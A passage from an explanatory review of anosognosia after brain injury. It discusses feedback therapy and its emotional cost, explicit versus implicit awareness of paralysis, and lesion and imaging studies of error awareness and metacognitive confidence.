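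Single cases are more useful for testing whether two abilities can change independently. In 2018, Facchin and colleagues treated one patient with prism adaptation, which involves practising reaching while wearing lenses that shift the view sideways. The patient's neglect improved but the unawareness of paralysis did not. This supports the separation between the two that Jehkonen and colleagues found by comparing patients.

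Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, describe another case, a man whom Gandola and colleagues treated with a weak electrical current over the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movement. With his eyes open, he recognised his paralysis when he tried to perform an action, but he remained unaware of it when he judged actions without attempting them. His online awareness had improved while his knowledge had not, which should not happen if the pyramid's order is strict. The effect was temporary and seen in one patient, but Abreu and colleagues' group averages could not have revealed a counterexample of this kind.

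Some patients recognise their paralysis only when an action fails. Bottini and colleagues suggest that, when asked in the abstract whether they can move an arm, these patients answer from their general knowledge that arms move and their memories of moving their own. A failed attempt gives them evidence against that answer, but they do not necessarily change it.

### Going back to the old belief

Sigala and colleagues describe people reverting to earlier beliefs after brain injury, which could also undo the benefit of feedback. Suppose the sales manager watches a recording of a meeting and agrees, with some embarrassment, that he asked the same question twice, but on Monday tells his therapist that he chairs meetings as well as he ever did.

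He may have forgotten the recording, as in mnemonic anosognosia. He may remember it but consider it a bad day, in which case his belief changed very little. Or he may have agreed on Friday only because the therapist was sitting next to him, as Joe did for six months. A therapist could start to tell these apart by asking about the meeting before asking about his ability. If he does not remember the recording, storage is the likely problem. If he describes the repeated question accurately and still says he chairs well, more recordings of the same kind may not help. He needs evidence that is harder to explain away, such as recordings of several different meetings.

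Researchers would also need to ask separately about the attempt a patient has just made and about future attempts. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (2021) introduced a task for paralysis that asks for both kinds of judgement, and tested it on 26 people with right-hemisphere strokes. Trials of feedback mostly use one questionnaire a week or more after the last session, which would miss a change in belief that lasted only an afternoon.

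### The emotional cost

Distress may explain why Allum and colleagues' patient went back to his old belief. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia*, reports that the man became extremely distressed when video feedback made him aware of his paralysis, and that after several sessions he tried to avoid any more. Gainotti takes this as support for the view that some patients deny a deficit because the injury has left them unable to tolerate the feelings that go with it.

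The controlled trials are more reassuring about mood. Schmidt and colleagues found no worsening at the end of treatment or two months later. In Ownsworth and colleagues' trial, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly in the error-based group. They improved in the errorless group, perhaps because those patients heard regular praise and never had to face a failure, but the difference between the groups was not significant. In both trials, therapists gave support along with the feedback. Ownsworth and colleagues also excluded people with severe mood symptoms that were not under effective treatment, so their results may not apply to the patients at greatest risk.

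Outside trials, patients who are more aware of their deficits tend to be more distressed. Bandiera and colleagues compared 60 patients with moderate to severe brain injuries and found more anxiety and depression among those who were more aware. Among the aware patients, those with greater disability had more anxiety and more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Patients may become distressed because they understand what they have lost.

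Mood may also affect awareness. In a 2014 experiment by Besharati and colleagues with eight stroke patients, negative comments on their performance, such as "This is wrong", improved awareness of paralysis, while positive comments had no effect. Low mood might therefore make patients more willing to accept bad news about themselves. If so, the encouragement therapists give to protect patients' mood could make feedback less effective.

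## Knowledge of a deficit that patients do not report

Most trials of feedback measure patients' awareness by what they say about themselves, which can overstate or understate it. Joe agreed with his therapists for six months while privately doubting them. Other patients deny a deficit but behave as if they knew of it. Suppose the sales manager tells everyone his memory is as good as ever, but since the crash has refused to take customers' calls unless a colleague listens in. His wife concludes that he knows more than he admits. She may be right, but he may just find phone calls tiring.

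### Awareness in words and awareness in behaviour

Explicit awareness is knowledge of a deficit that the patient can state. Implicit awareness is knowledge that researchers infer from his behaviour, reaction times or bodily responses when he does not acknowledge the deficit in words. The pyramid and dynamic models divide awareness by what the patient knows and when he knows it. The division into explicit and implicit concerns the form in which the knowledge shows itself, so it applies to every kind of awareness in those models, as with this man whose left arm and leg are paralysed:

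| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing of the deficit | Says that his left side is paralysed | Denies it, but reacts unusually to sentences about paralysis |
| Noticing a problem as it happens | Says "my arm isn't moving" | Switches to the right hand without comment |
| Foreseeing a problem | Says he will need help to stand up | Claims he can walk, but waits for the nurse before he tries |

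Implicit awareness is therefore not a weaker grade of explicit awareness. A man may flatly deny his paralysis even though he allows for it in every movement, while another may say that his arm is "a bit weak" but never act on that knowledge.

Some authors write as if implicit and emergent awareness were the same. Esposito, Palermo and colleagues (2023), for example, refer to "implicit (emergent) awareness" in *Implicit Selective Attention*. In research on paralysis, however, emergent awareness is explicit, because the term usually means that the patient says an action is failing while attempting it.

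DICE and the Cognitive Awareness Model both let information affect behaviour without reaching awareness, but the implicit route starts in a different place in each model. In DICE it starts in the specialised modules. This accounts for how amnesic patients learn skills without remembering their lessons, but it accounts less well for implicit awareness of a deficit, because a damaged module produces no signal that anything is wrong. That information would have to come from another source, such as the sight of the motionless arm.

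In later versions of the Cognitive Awareness Model, the implicit route presumably starts at the comparator and bypasses the metacognitive awareness system. If so, implicit awareness could help clinicians distinguish primary from executive anosognosia, because the comparator still works in the primary form but not in the executive form.

### Two experiments with words about disability

Patients have less control over how fast they respond than over what they say, so response times may reveal knowledge they do not report. In *Attention and emotion in anosognosia*, Nardone, Ward and colleagues (2007) timed responses to see how emotionally threatening words, including words related to disability, affected attention in patients who were aware of their deficit and patients who were not. When the words were threatening, the aware patients responded faster and the unaware patients responded more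 slowly.

Nardone and colleagues attributed the effect to associations that the patients had recently learned. A word such as "walking" may become threatening to someone who has just lost the ability to walk. If it slows the responses of a patient who insists that he can walk, he seems to have connected the word with a loss. They took the slowing as support for implicit awareness, and noted that earlier research had described the same pattern as repression, the process of keeping distressing thoughts out of consciousness.

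The aware patients complicate this reading, because they certainly knew about their disability and yet sped up. Slowing therefore cannot be the usual effect of knowing about a deficit. At best, it is the effect of knowing about a deficit without acknowledging it, as the repression account proposes.

Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, compared implicit and explicit responses to the same material in 14 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and left-sided paralysis. Seven had anosognosia, and the other seven, who acknowledged their paralysis, served as controls.

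In the implicit task, patients heard or read brief sentences and had to complete each one with a word other than the one that came automatically. In an invented example, "Since his stroke he has been unable to move his left…", the patient must avoid saying "arm". Some sentences were about the patients' deficits, some had other emotionally negative themes, and some were neutral. In the explicit task, patients rated how relevant the same sentences were to themselves.

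Comparison with the neutral and negative sentences isolates the effect of the deficit. Suppose a patient takes 3.0 seconds on neutral sentences, 3.4 on sentences about other unpleasant subjects and 4.2 on sentences about paralysis. Unpleasant subjects slow him by 0.4 seconds and paralysis by 1.2, so unpleasantness does not account for the remaining 0.8 seconds of delay on the paralysis sentences.

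On this kind of comparison, the anosognosic group was significantly slower than the aware group with deficit-related sentences, even though they denied that those sentences applied to them. When Fotopoulou and colleagues analysed the seven anosognosic patients individually, six also differed significantly from the controls. The seventh showed no implicit awareness.

Six of the seven patients showed implicit awareness, but the sample is so small that the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 42 to 99.6 per cent. The true proportion among such patients could therefore be below half. The experiment is better evidence that explicit and implicit responses can differ than of how often they do.

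Fotopoulou and colleagues concluded that the patients had information about their paralysis that they could not turn into conscious, personal awareness. In a summary from King's College London, Fotopoulou attributes this to brain damage that impairs patients' ability to integrate these memories, and the emotions associated with them, into a stable awareness of themselves. On her account, unlike in repression, the patients are not protecting themselves from the knowledge. The response times do not distinguish between the two accounts.

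### What patients choose to do

Behaviour is a more practical test. A man with one working hand may say that both are fine but grip a tray of glasses in the middle, as though he knew he could use only one. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) measured implicit awareness in 12 people with anosognosia for hemiplegia by comparing what they said with how they moved. Not all patients show it. *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness* (Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues, 2013) found none in its two anosognosic patients. Where implicit awareness is present, it may keep patients safe. *Modulating anosognosia for hemiplegia* (D'Imperio, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2017) points out that implicitly aware patients will not try to stand up alone and will ask for help, and that rehabilitation generally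 works better for them.

D'Imperio and colleagues tested whether danger makes patients more aware of their paralysis. Eight anosognosic and eight aware patients attempted 20 actions that their paralysis made impossible. Ten were potentially dangerous, such as going downstairs or cutting their nails with scissors, and ten were similar but safe, such as using a lift or drawing a line with a ruler. The patients said whether they could do each action and, if so, how well on a scale of 1 to 10. They answered in an interview and again just before, during and after each failed attempt. Staff stopped every attempt before anyone could get hurt.

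The anosognosic patients' ratings became more realistic during and after the attempts. Patients also gave lower ratings to dangerous actions, but both groups did this, and it did not depend on whether they were attempting the action or only talking about it. The effect may therefore have little to do with hidden knowledge of paralysis. Anyone might rate their ability to move a large pan of water more cautiously than their ability to move a tray, and some of the pairs, such as walking and using a wheelchair, probably differed in difficulty as well as danger.

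The experiment also concerns explicit awareness, because D'Imperio and colleagues scored patients' spoken ratings and not what they chose to do. It shows that a patient's stated opinion can become more accurate when he tries to act, but not that he already held the more accurate opinion before he tried.

### Asking about someone else

Patients may also give different answers when the examiner changes the question. Marcel, Tegnér and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, studied 64 stroke patients with hemiplegia and a comparison group. They tested movement and sensation, interviewed the patients, and asked them to estimate their abilities before and after attempting tasks.

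*Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* (Aimola Davies, White and Davies, 2010) describes two versions of Marcel and colleagues' questions about tasks that need both hands or both legs. In one, the examiner asked the patient how well he could tie a knot in his present state, compared with his normal ability, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). In the other, she asked how well she could tie a knot if she were in his present state. Some patients with right-hemisphere strokes gave themselves higher scores than they gave the examiner.

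Such a patient appears to know how his condition would affect a person's ability to tie a knot, but not to apply that knowledge to himself. This is still explicit awareness, because he gives the answer in words. He can state a fact when it is described one way and deny it when it is described another way, so an interviewer who asks only one question may underestimate what he knows.

Several explanations fit the result. Thinking about oneself may call up memories of an arm that always worked, as Bottini and colleagues suggest, while thinking about the examiner requires reasoning from the present facts. Attributing a disability to someone else may also be less painful than admitting one's own. The patient may also think he copes better than other people, as many people without brain damage do. Ruling out this last explanation requires showing that the gap between the two answers is larger in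 anosognosic patients than in aware ones.

The finding is also inconsistent across studies. Berti and colleagues used a similar protocol in 1996 and found no difference between the two forms of the question. Some patients judge another disabled person accurately while misjudging themselves, but D'Imperio and colleagues note that most people with anosognosia for hemiplegia also fail to recognise paralysis in others. Asking these patients about the examiner would not be expected to reveal hidden knowledge. More recently, *Awareness is in the eye of the observer* supported the effect, reporting preserved third-person awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia.

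### Admitting paralysis and acting as if unimpaired

Clinicians also describe the reverse pattern, in which patients admit that they are paralysed but then behave as if they were not, for example by getting out of bed as though both legs would hold them.

Aimola Davies and colleagues recount a case from House and Hodges (1988) that comes close to this. Six months after a stroke that paralysed her left side, an 89-year-old woman acknowledged that her left arm was weak. After a demonstration, she rated the strength of her left elbow and hand as zero out of ten and that of her hip, knee and foot as two. Yet she insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if the staff would let her, when in fact she could not leave her wheelchair.

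Her admission and her claim were both verbal, so the case does not separate explicit from implicit awareness. She knew about her paralysis but did not recognize its consequences, much like the sales manager with his memory problems. In the pyramid model, she had only the more basic form of intellectual awareness.

This pattern seems to be common after right-hemisphere strokes. The table gives the number of Marcel and colleagues' patients who were unaware of each problem, calculated from the percentages that Aimola Davies and colleagues report.

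| Unaware of | Right-hemisphere stroke | Left-hemisphere stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed arm | 12 of 42 | 0 of 22 |
| Paralysed leg | 12 of 41 | 2 of 22 |
| Effects on daily activities | 22 of 42 | 3 of 22 |

At least ten of the right-hemisphere patients must have acknowledged the deficit in their arm but misjudged its effects on daily life, even if all 12 who denied the deficit also misjudged its effects.

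However, answers about daily life that seem overconfident can be correct. Aimola Davies and colleagues asked a man whose right side was completely paralysed whether he could tie a handkerchief to a ring. He said yes, which sounded like anosognosia, but he then did it with his left hand.

A paralysed patient who gets out of bed and falls is also hard to interpret. He may not know about his paralysis in the way that guides action, or he may know about it and act out of habit, as people reach for a light switch during a power cut. He may also be impulsive or have briefly forgotten. An action taken without thinking is weak evidence about what a person knows. A plan that ignored the paralysis, such as arranging to meet a friend at the top of the stairs, would be stronger evidence that he does not know about it.

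### From a slow response to hidden knowledge

To infer from a slowed response that a patient knows about his deficit, one must assume that the slowing comes from what the sentence is about, that he connects this topic with himself, and that he is unable to say so. There could be another explanation at each step.

Slowness alone can create a difference between groups. If everybody takes 10 per cent longer over sentences about paralysis than over neutral ones, a patient who takes two seconds over a neutral sentence will slow down by 0.2 seconds and one who takes four will slow down by 0.4. The slower patient then appears to have a special difficulty with paralysis. Comparing the groups by percentages as well as seconds would show whether this had happened. Fotopoulou and colleagues also compared sentences about deficits with sentences on other negative themes, which gives some protection, provided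 that the two kinds were equally hard to complete wrongly.

#### Partial explicit awareness

Some patients classified as anosognosic can say a good deal about their deficit. One man in D'Imperio and colleagues' anosognosic group said that he could not move his left arm. But he did not accept that he was paralysed, said he moved the arm less because of pain, and was sure that he could light a fire. If such a man slowed down over sentences about paralysis, the knowledge he could already express would be enough to explain it.

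Response times may also be a more sensitive measure of knowledge than questions. If knowledge of paralysis ran from 0 to 10, with responses slowing from 3 upwards and patients admitting the paralysis from 6 upwards, a patient at 4 would respond slowly but deny the paralysis. He would look like a case of implicit awareness, but he would only have less of the same knowledge than an aware patient.

This account predicts that aware patients, at 8 or 9 on the scale, will slow down at least as much as anosognosic patients. But Nardone and colleagues' aware patients speeded up, and Fotopoulou and colleagues' aware patients slowed less than the anosognosic ones. A single scale of knowledge can explain these results only with an extra assumption, for example that patients who talk about their paralysis every day get used to the words. In that case, patients who have only just become aware of their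 paralysis should still be slow.

#### Reluctance to say it

A patient who knew about his paralysis but did not want to discuss it would also respond slowly and deny it. His rating of a sentence as irrelevant would show what he was willing to tell the examiner. In repression, the patient would not be conscious of withholding anything, but ratings and response times alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

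*Anosognosia as motivated unawareness* defends a version of the repression account, in which anosognosia is partly a process of psychological defence. It cites as evidence implicit awareness, changes in awareness over time and the dramatic effects of psychological treatment. The argument depends on reading slowed responses as knowledge of the deficit, so it cannot independently support that reading.

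Motive may also not be the whole explanation. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) recount in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* that even proponents of purely motivational theories came to accept that these could not explain why right-hemisphere damage causes anosognosia more often than left-hemisphere damage. Left-hemisphere damage can paralyse the right side, which is at least as upsetting for most people. They also cite research in which denial behaviour soon after a stroke was independent of anosognosia and was associated with less fear at the time and more depression later. Researchers could therefore measure denial separately and check whether it predicts the slowing.

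#### Processing the words without applying them to oneself

Words about paralysis may slow anosognosic patients down because the subject is a source of conflict, even if they have no hidden knowledge of their deficit. A man whom the police wrongly accuse of theft may likewise react strongly to the word "thief", though he has stolen nothing. Doctors, nurses and relatives keep telling anosognosic patients that they are paralysed, and the patients keep disagreeing. Aware patients hear the same words on the same wards without this conflict, because they agree that they are paralysed.

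This explanation fits the difference between the groups as well as implicit awareness does, and neither experiment was designed to exclude it. Researchers could test it using deficits that staff have never mentioned to the patient. Suppose a patient has anosognosia for both paralysis and neglect, but his doctors have discussed only the paralysis. He should slow down only over sentences about paralysis if the cause is conflict, but over sentences about either deficit if he has implicit awareness of both. Researchers could also include a false claim that staff had repeatedly made to the patient, though it would be hard to justify misleading patients for this purpose.

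#### Changes over time

A patient may also know about his paralysis at one moment and not at another. Aimola Davies and colleagues describe a study by Willanger and colleagues (1981) of 55 patients with right-hemisphere damage. Eleven acknowledged their paralysis or weakness only after an examiner showed them that they could not move the limb properly, and usually not for long. Another 14 denied the deficit even after at least three demonstrations.

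If patients complete the timed task in the morning and the ratings in the afternoon, a change in explicit awareness in between could look like a gap between implicit and explicit awareness. To guard against this, researchers could ask for a rating immediately after each timed response, or repeat both tasks in the opposite order. If the slowing appeared only when the patient also admitted his paralysis, it would not be evidence of implicit awareness.

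### What a double dissociation would need

To show that explicit and implicit awareness are separate, researchers need some patients who show implicit awareness of a deficit they deny, and others who admit a deficit but show no implicit awareness of it. Langer and Bogousslavsky say that researchers have demonstrated a double dissociation between unawareness and denial. They cite people who are aware of a limitation but do not acknowledge it in an interview, and people who acknowledge paralysis but do not appreciate its practical consequences. These examples concern different pieces of knowledge, the paralysis in one and its consequences in the other, so they do not show a double dissociation between explicit and implicit awareness of the same thing.

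A better test would keep the deficit, the occasion and the standard of comparison the same, and use an implicit measure on which aware people reliably show their knowledge. Slowed responses are not such a measure, because aware patients do not show this slowing. A person who admitted his paralysis and responded at normal speed would therefore resemble the controls, and would not be evidence for the missing half of the dissociation, explicit knowledge without implicit knowledge.

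Patients' choice of action is a more suitable test of implicit awareness. Patients with one working hand who are aware of their paralysis would be expected to grip a tray in the middle or ask for help. A patient who did either while denying the paralysis would have implicit awareness without explicit awareness. A patient who admitted the paralysis but repeatedly tried to lift the tray by both ends would have explicit awareness without implicit awareness. The task should be unfamiliar, so that patients do not act out of habit, and they should have time to look at the tray and plan.

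The tray test of implicit awareness should also have more than one trial. If patients who know about their paralysis still choose the wrong grip one time in ten, a single trial would wrongly class 10 per cent of them as lacking implicit awareness. Requiring at least four wrong grips in five attempts would reduce that figure to about 1 in 2,000, as long as one mistake did not make the next more likely. Patients with neglect would need a separate check, because those who do not see the left end of the tray may grip it in the middle of the part they see.

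In 2013, Mograbi and Morris, who revised the Cognitive Awareness Model, used its implicit route to explain implicit awareness of a deficit that patients deny. Their account does not require patients to be hiding anything or protecting themselves from distress.

The model could also produce the opposite pattern. A patient with executive anosognosia may admit that his arm is paralysed because he has stored what his doctors told him. But when he tries to pick up the tray, he gets no signal that his left hand has not taken hold, and he may make the same mistake next time. If this is right, his admission should depend heavily on what people have told him, and he should be no better than other anosognosic patients at noticing a failure that nobody has pointed out.

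## Whether different kinds of awareness depend on different brain systems

According to the Cognitive Awareness Model, an injury can stop patients from detecting their lapses or from storing what they detect. If these abilities depend on different parts of the brain, injuries in different places should impair them. The same reasoning applies to the levels of the pyramid model and to knowledge and online awareness in the dynamic model. Therapists can use these distinctions without knowing the anatomy, but anatomical evidence could show whether a distinction reflects separate brain systems or only the way awareness is tested.

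### What would count as evidence

Suppose that damage to brain area A left patients knowing that their memory was poor but unable to notice their lapses, while damage to area B left them noticing each lapse but believing that their memory was fine. This pattern, called a double dissociation, would be strong evidence that the two abilities depend on different brain systems.

Patients with damage to area A who fail to notice lapses but know about their deficit would not be enough on their own to show that the two kinds of awareness depend on different systems. A single system might support both, with noticing lapses needing 80 per cent of its capacity and knowing about the deficit only 40 per cent. An injury that left 60 per cent of the capacity would then impair noticing and spare knowledge. Finding patients who notice their lapses but do not know about their deficit would rule out this explanation,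 because no injury to that system could produce that pattern.

Researchers also have to give every patient both tests and show that an ability that seems spared really is, because a large impairment can fail to reach statistical significance in a group of five or seven patients. Brain imaging can show that a region is active when people judge themselves, but not that they need the region to do so.

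### Damage to the left and right frontal lobes

Hoerold, Pender and Robertson (2013), in *Metacognitive and online error awareness deficits after prefrontal cortex lesions*, compared patients who had damage to the left or right prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, with patients who had damage further back on either side. They measured both metacognitive knowledge and how well patients noticed their errors as they happened.

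The frontal patients were impaired on both measures. This supports a role for the frontal lobes in awareness, but it doesn't show that the two measures depend on different brain systems, because both impairments went with damage to the same part of the brain. The two measures did not correlate significantly, which Hoerold and colleagues took as a sign that distinct brain systems may underlie them. However, a weak correlation could also come from a small sample or unreliable measures, as with O'Keeffe and colleagues' 31 patients.

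Hoerold and colleagues proposed that knowledge of deficits depends on both frontal lobes, while processing errors from moment to moment depends more on the right one. If so, left frontal damage should impair knowledge but largely spare the ability to notice errors, and right frontal damage should impair both. The pattern after left frontal damage would be hard for the pyramid model to explain, since patients would notice their errors while knowing little about their deficits. But the proposal includes no area where damage would impair noticing and spare knowledge, so even if later studies confirmed it, they would show only a single dissociation.

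The frontal patients also had a weaker autonomic response (an automatic bodily reaction, such as sweating or a change in heart rate) to errors they were aware of. Sigala and colleagues describe a theory that could explain this. It proposes that the front of the insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, turns bodily signals into feelings, and that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, then uses those feelings to choose responses and regulate the body. A patient with damage to this system might say "that was wrong" without the usual bodily reaction. He would have explicit awareness of the error without one of its implicit signs. Research on paralysis has not established this half of the explicit–implicit dissociation. However, if the patient's body also reacted weakly to a sudden noise, the weak response might not be specific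 to errors.

### Reporting errors without the early error signal

When people press the wrong key in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage within about a tenth of a second. This error-related negativity probably comes from the dorsal (upper) anterior cingulate cortex. Because it arrives so early, it plausibly marks the moment when the brain detects a mismatch.

Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, tested whether people need this signal to become aware of an error. They studied seven men with damage to the rostral (forward) part of the anterior cingulate cortex and the neighbouring prefrontal cortex, seven with damage outside the frontal lobes, and seven healthy men. Participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, ignoring arrows above and below it that sometimes pointed the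 other way. After each response, they said aloud whether they had been right or wrong.

| Group | Voltage after errors minus voltage after correct answers (microvolts) | Accuracy of spoken judgements (50 = chance, 100 = perfect) | Gain in accuracy on the trial after an error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cingulate damage | −1.8 | 97.7 | −1.8 |
| Damage outside the frontal lobes | −10.6 | 97.7 | 3.5 |
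| Healthy | −9.6 | 99.0 | 3.7 |

The men with cingulate damage had a fairly normal negative voltage after errors, but their voltage after correct answers was also negative, so the signal barely distinguished the two. They still judged their answers almost perfectly, and a later positive voltage, which other studies link to awareness of errors, did not differ significantly between the groups. After an error, they slowed down as much as the other men but, unlike them, did not become more accurate. People can apparently know that they have made a mistake without the early signal, but they may need it to do better next time.

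The spoken judgements were nearly perfect in every group, so the test could have missed a mild impairment. The question mark also prompted participants to judge every response, whereas the sales manager has to notice his mistakes in a meeting without being prompted.

An earlier experiment without that prompt gives less certain results. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008), in *Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex Plays a Necessary Role in Rapid Error Prediction*, tested five patients with damage centred on the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and 19 healthy people on a similar task with arrows. In one version, participants pressed an extra key whenever they thought they had made an error. The four patients who could do this version reported 43 per cent of their errors, against 64 per cent for the healthy group. The difference was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval, from about 8 points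 in the patients' favour to 50 points against them, is too wide to show that their awareness was intact.

When Modirrousta and Fellows asked participants to correct their errors, the patients corrected 66 per cent and the healthy group 68 per cent. But the patients took 709 milliseconds on average, compared with 223 for the healthy group. Healthy people can correct a slip this quickly because the brain seems to monitor a copy of its own movement command, without waiting to see the result. The patients apparently relied on a slower route.

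A second task tested how sure participants were as they responded. They watched a series of letters and pressed one key if they were certain that a letter matched the one two places earlier, and another if they were only somewhat certain. Healthy people were only somewhat certain on 70 per cent of their false alarms and 15 per cent of their correct responses. For the patients, the figures were 14 and 17 per cent, so they were about as sure of their mistakes as of their correct answers. Only three patients and four healthy people made enough false alarms for this comparison.

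Modirrousta and Fellows conclude that damage to this region impairs the ability to predict errors but not the ability to recognise them afterwards. In separate experiments, the same five patients were poor at predicting whether they would remember something. Fleming and Dolan (2012) suggest a similar division in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*. They review evidence that accurate judgements after a task depend on the lateral (outer) prefrontal cortex, while judgements beforehand may depend on the medial (inner) part.

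This is the closest anatomical counterpart to the pyramid's distinction between anticipatory and emergent awareness. But predicting a wrong key press a fraction of a second ahead is very different from a man realising at his front door that he will forget nine ingredients. O'Keeffe and colleagues also found a strong correlation between predicting scores and catching errors, which suggests that the two abilities overlap.

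The reverse pattern, in which patients have a normal early signal but do not know that they have made a mistake, is missing too. Researchers would need such patients to complete the double dissociation. According to Maier and colleagues, other researchers have found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, or to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, impairs awareness of errors. But damage to either area also weakens the early signal.

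### Confidence in what one sees and what one remembers

Awareness of different abilities might also depend on different brain systems, since patients often recognise one deficit and miss another. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested this in seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead. They compared them with 11 patients who had temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In both patient groups, surgery for tumours or epilepsy had caused most or all of the damage.

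In the perception task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. In the memory task, they studied 50 words, then saw pairs of words and picked the studied word from each. After every answer they rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

Fleming and colleagues measured discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence can hide a failure of discrimination. For example, two people might each get 65 out of 100 answers right. One gives a confidence of 5 to every right answer and 2 to every wrong one, which averages 3.95, while the other gives about 4 to every answer. Their average confidence is nearly the same, but only the first person's ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

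Discrimination also tends to look better on easier tasks. Fleming and colleagues therefore divided it by how well each person could tell the stimuli apart, so a ratio of 1 meant confidence was as informative as it could be at that level of performance.

| Group | Perception | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal damage | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe damage | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy | 0.88 | 1.09 |

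The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct answers or in average confidence on either task. The prefrontal patients were about half as good as they could have been at telling which of their perceptual judgements were right, but they were normal at telling which of their memory judgements were right. The difference in this ability between the two tasks was also significant (*p* = 0.010).

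Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single dissociation. They think judging perception is unlikely to be harder than judging memory, because both tasks asked for the same kind of rating. But healthy people also had a lower ratio for perception, so it could still be harder. The perception task also used dots while the memory task used words, and some patients had damage beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex.

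Evidence for the other half comes from separate studies, cited by Fleming and colleagues, in which damage to the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, changed patients' confidence in their memories but left memory itself intact. Testing such patients on the dots as well would show whether they have the reverse pattern. *Thinking about thinking*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, also reports that the regions involved in judging oneself differ between domains.

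Work with monkeys complicates a simple split between perception and memory. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that macaques need part of the prefrontal cortex to judge their own memories. Fleming and colleagues' patients had damage to a different part, so the results are compatible, but memory judgements evidently also involve the prefrontal cortex.

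The experiment fits the view of Crosson and colleagues that awareness can differ from one area of functioning to another. The experiment cannot separate the levels of their pyramid, because participants always rated their confidence after answering. The prefrontal patients judged the dots as well as the other participants, so they had no deficit on that task to be unaware of. They lacked a sense of which answers were wrong, and it is uncertain how often this leads to unawareness of a deficit in daily life.

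### Imaging after head injury and stroke

Terneusen and colleagues searched 20 years of research, up to November 2019, for MRI studies of people's awareness of their cognitive and behavioural deficits after brain injury. They screened 4,658 titles and included eight papers. None of the studies asked patients to predict their performance before a task, so the review has no direct evidence from the usual test of anticipatory awareness.

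Five of the papers used a task to measure awareness. In one, patients judged whether adjectives described them, which is closer to self-knowledge than to noticing errors. Two of the other four reported on the same study, so three independent samples have a measure of online awareness.

The questionnaire studies mostly suggested a link between impaired awareness and damage to the frontal lobes, especially the right one. Schmitz and colleagues found that impaired awareness correlated at 0.44 with damage to the right frontal lobe and 0.29 with damage to the left. Neither correlation was significant, and the sample was small, so the difference between them could easily be chance. Bivona and colleagues found more frontal lesions in patients with impaired awareness, but Terneusen and colleagues rated the quality of that study as poor. Lesimple and colleagues found that impaired awareness correlated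 at 0.26 with a measure of damage throughout the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions.

Ham and colleagues (2014) compared how brain regions work together in people with traumatic brain injuries whose self-awareness was impaired, others with such injuries whose self-awareness was adequate, and healthy people. Participants did a stop-signal task, in which they had to cancel a response when a signal appeared.

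At rest, patients with impaired awareness had weaker functional connectivity in the frontoparietal control network, meaning that activity in its regions rose and fell together less. The weaker links involved the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and two regions of the right frontal lobe. When these patients made errors, the left insula and the nearby parietal operculum were more active than in patients with adequate awareness. On scans, the tracts joining the cingulate cortex to the insula did not differ significantly between the patient groups. The patients' lesions overlapped too little for a formal comparison.

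Awareness may therefore fail because brain regions do not work together, even when no single region is damaged in every patient. But Ham and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The impaired group also responded more slowly and less consistently, which could account for some of the extra activity. They also slowed down more after errors, so their brains apparently registered the errors in some form. Most importantly, the study compared more aware patients with less aware ones and did not test whether two kinds of awareness depend on different networks.

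Garcia-Cordero and colleagues compared explicit and implicit awareness in stroke patients who had to pick the largest circle on a screen. For the explicit measure, patients rated their confidence. For the implicit one, they could either bet on their answer, winning or losing three points, or take a guaranteed single point. Lesions around the frontal and temporal lobes and the insula were associated with worse scores on the implicit measure, while the explicit measure was related to lesions in the ventromedial frontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes.

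Neither score measures awareness well, so the apparent difference in anatomy between implicit and explicit awareness may not be real. The explicit score was patients' average confidence, which can't show whether they judged themselves accurately unless researchers compare it with their performance. The implicit score was the share of trials on which patients gambled. A gamble is worth more on average than the safe point only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a patient who rarely gambles may be unsure of his answers or may just dislike losing points.

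Grossner and colleagues, whose two papers used the same sample, had a better measure that combined confidence with accuracy. Their patients with head injuries discriminated as well as healthy people did. Stronger connections between two brain networks were associated with better discrimination in the patients and worse discrimination in the healthy group, but these results barely reached significance (*p* = 0.047 and 0.038) and were not corrected for multiple tests.

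Terneusen and colleagues associate each level of Stuss's hierarchy with its own pattern of brain changes. However, the patterns come from different patients, tests and scanning methods. Any of these differences could make the results for two levels look different even if both depended on the same system.

### Three disconnected systems in unawareness of paralysis

Research on unawareness of paralysis has larger samples. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) studied 174 people with right-hemisphere strokes and severe weakness or paralysis of the left arm, of whom 95 were unaware of the paralysis and 79 were aware of it. They suspected that strokes also cause unawareness by cutting the connections between brain areas. Earlier studies had tended to implicate single areas, such as the lateral premotor cortex or the insula.

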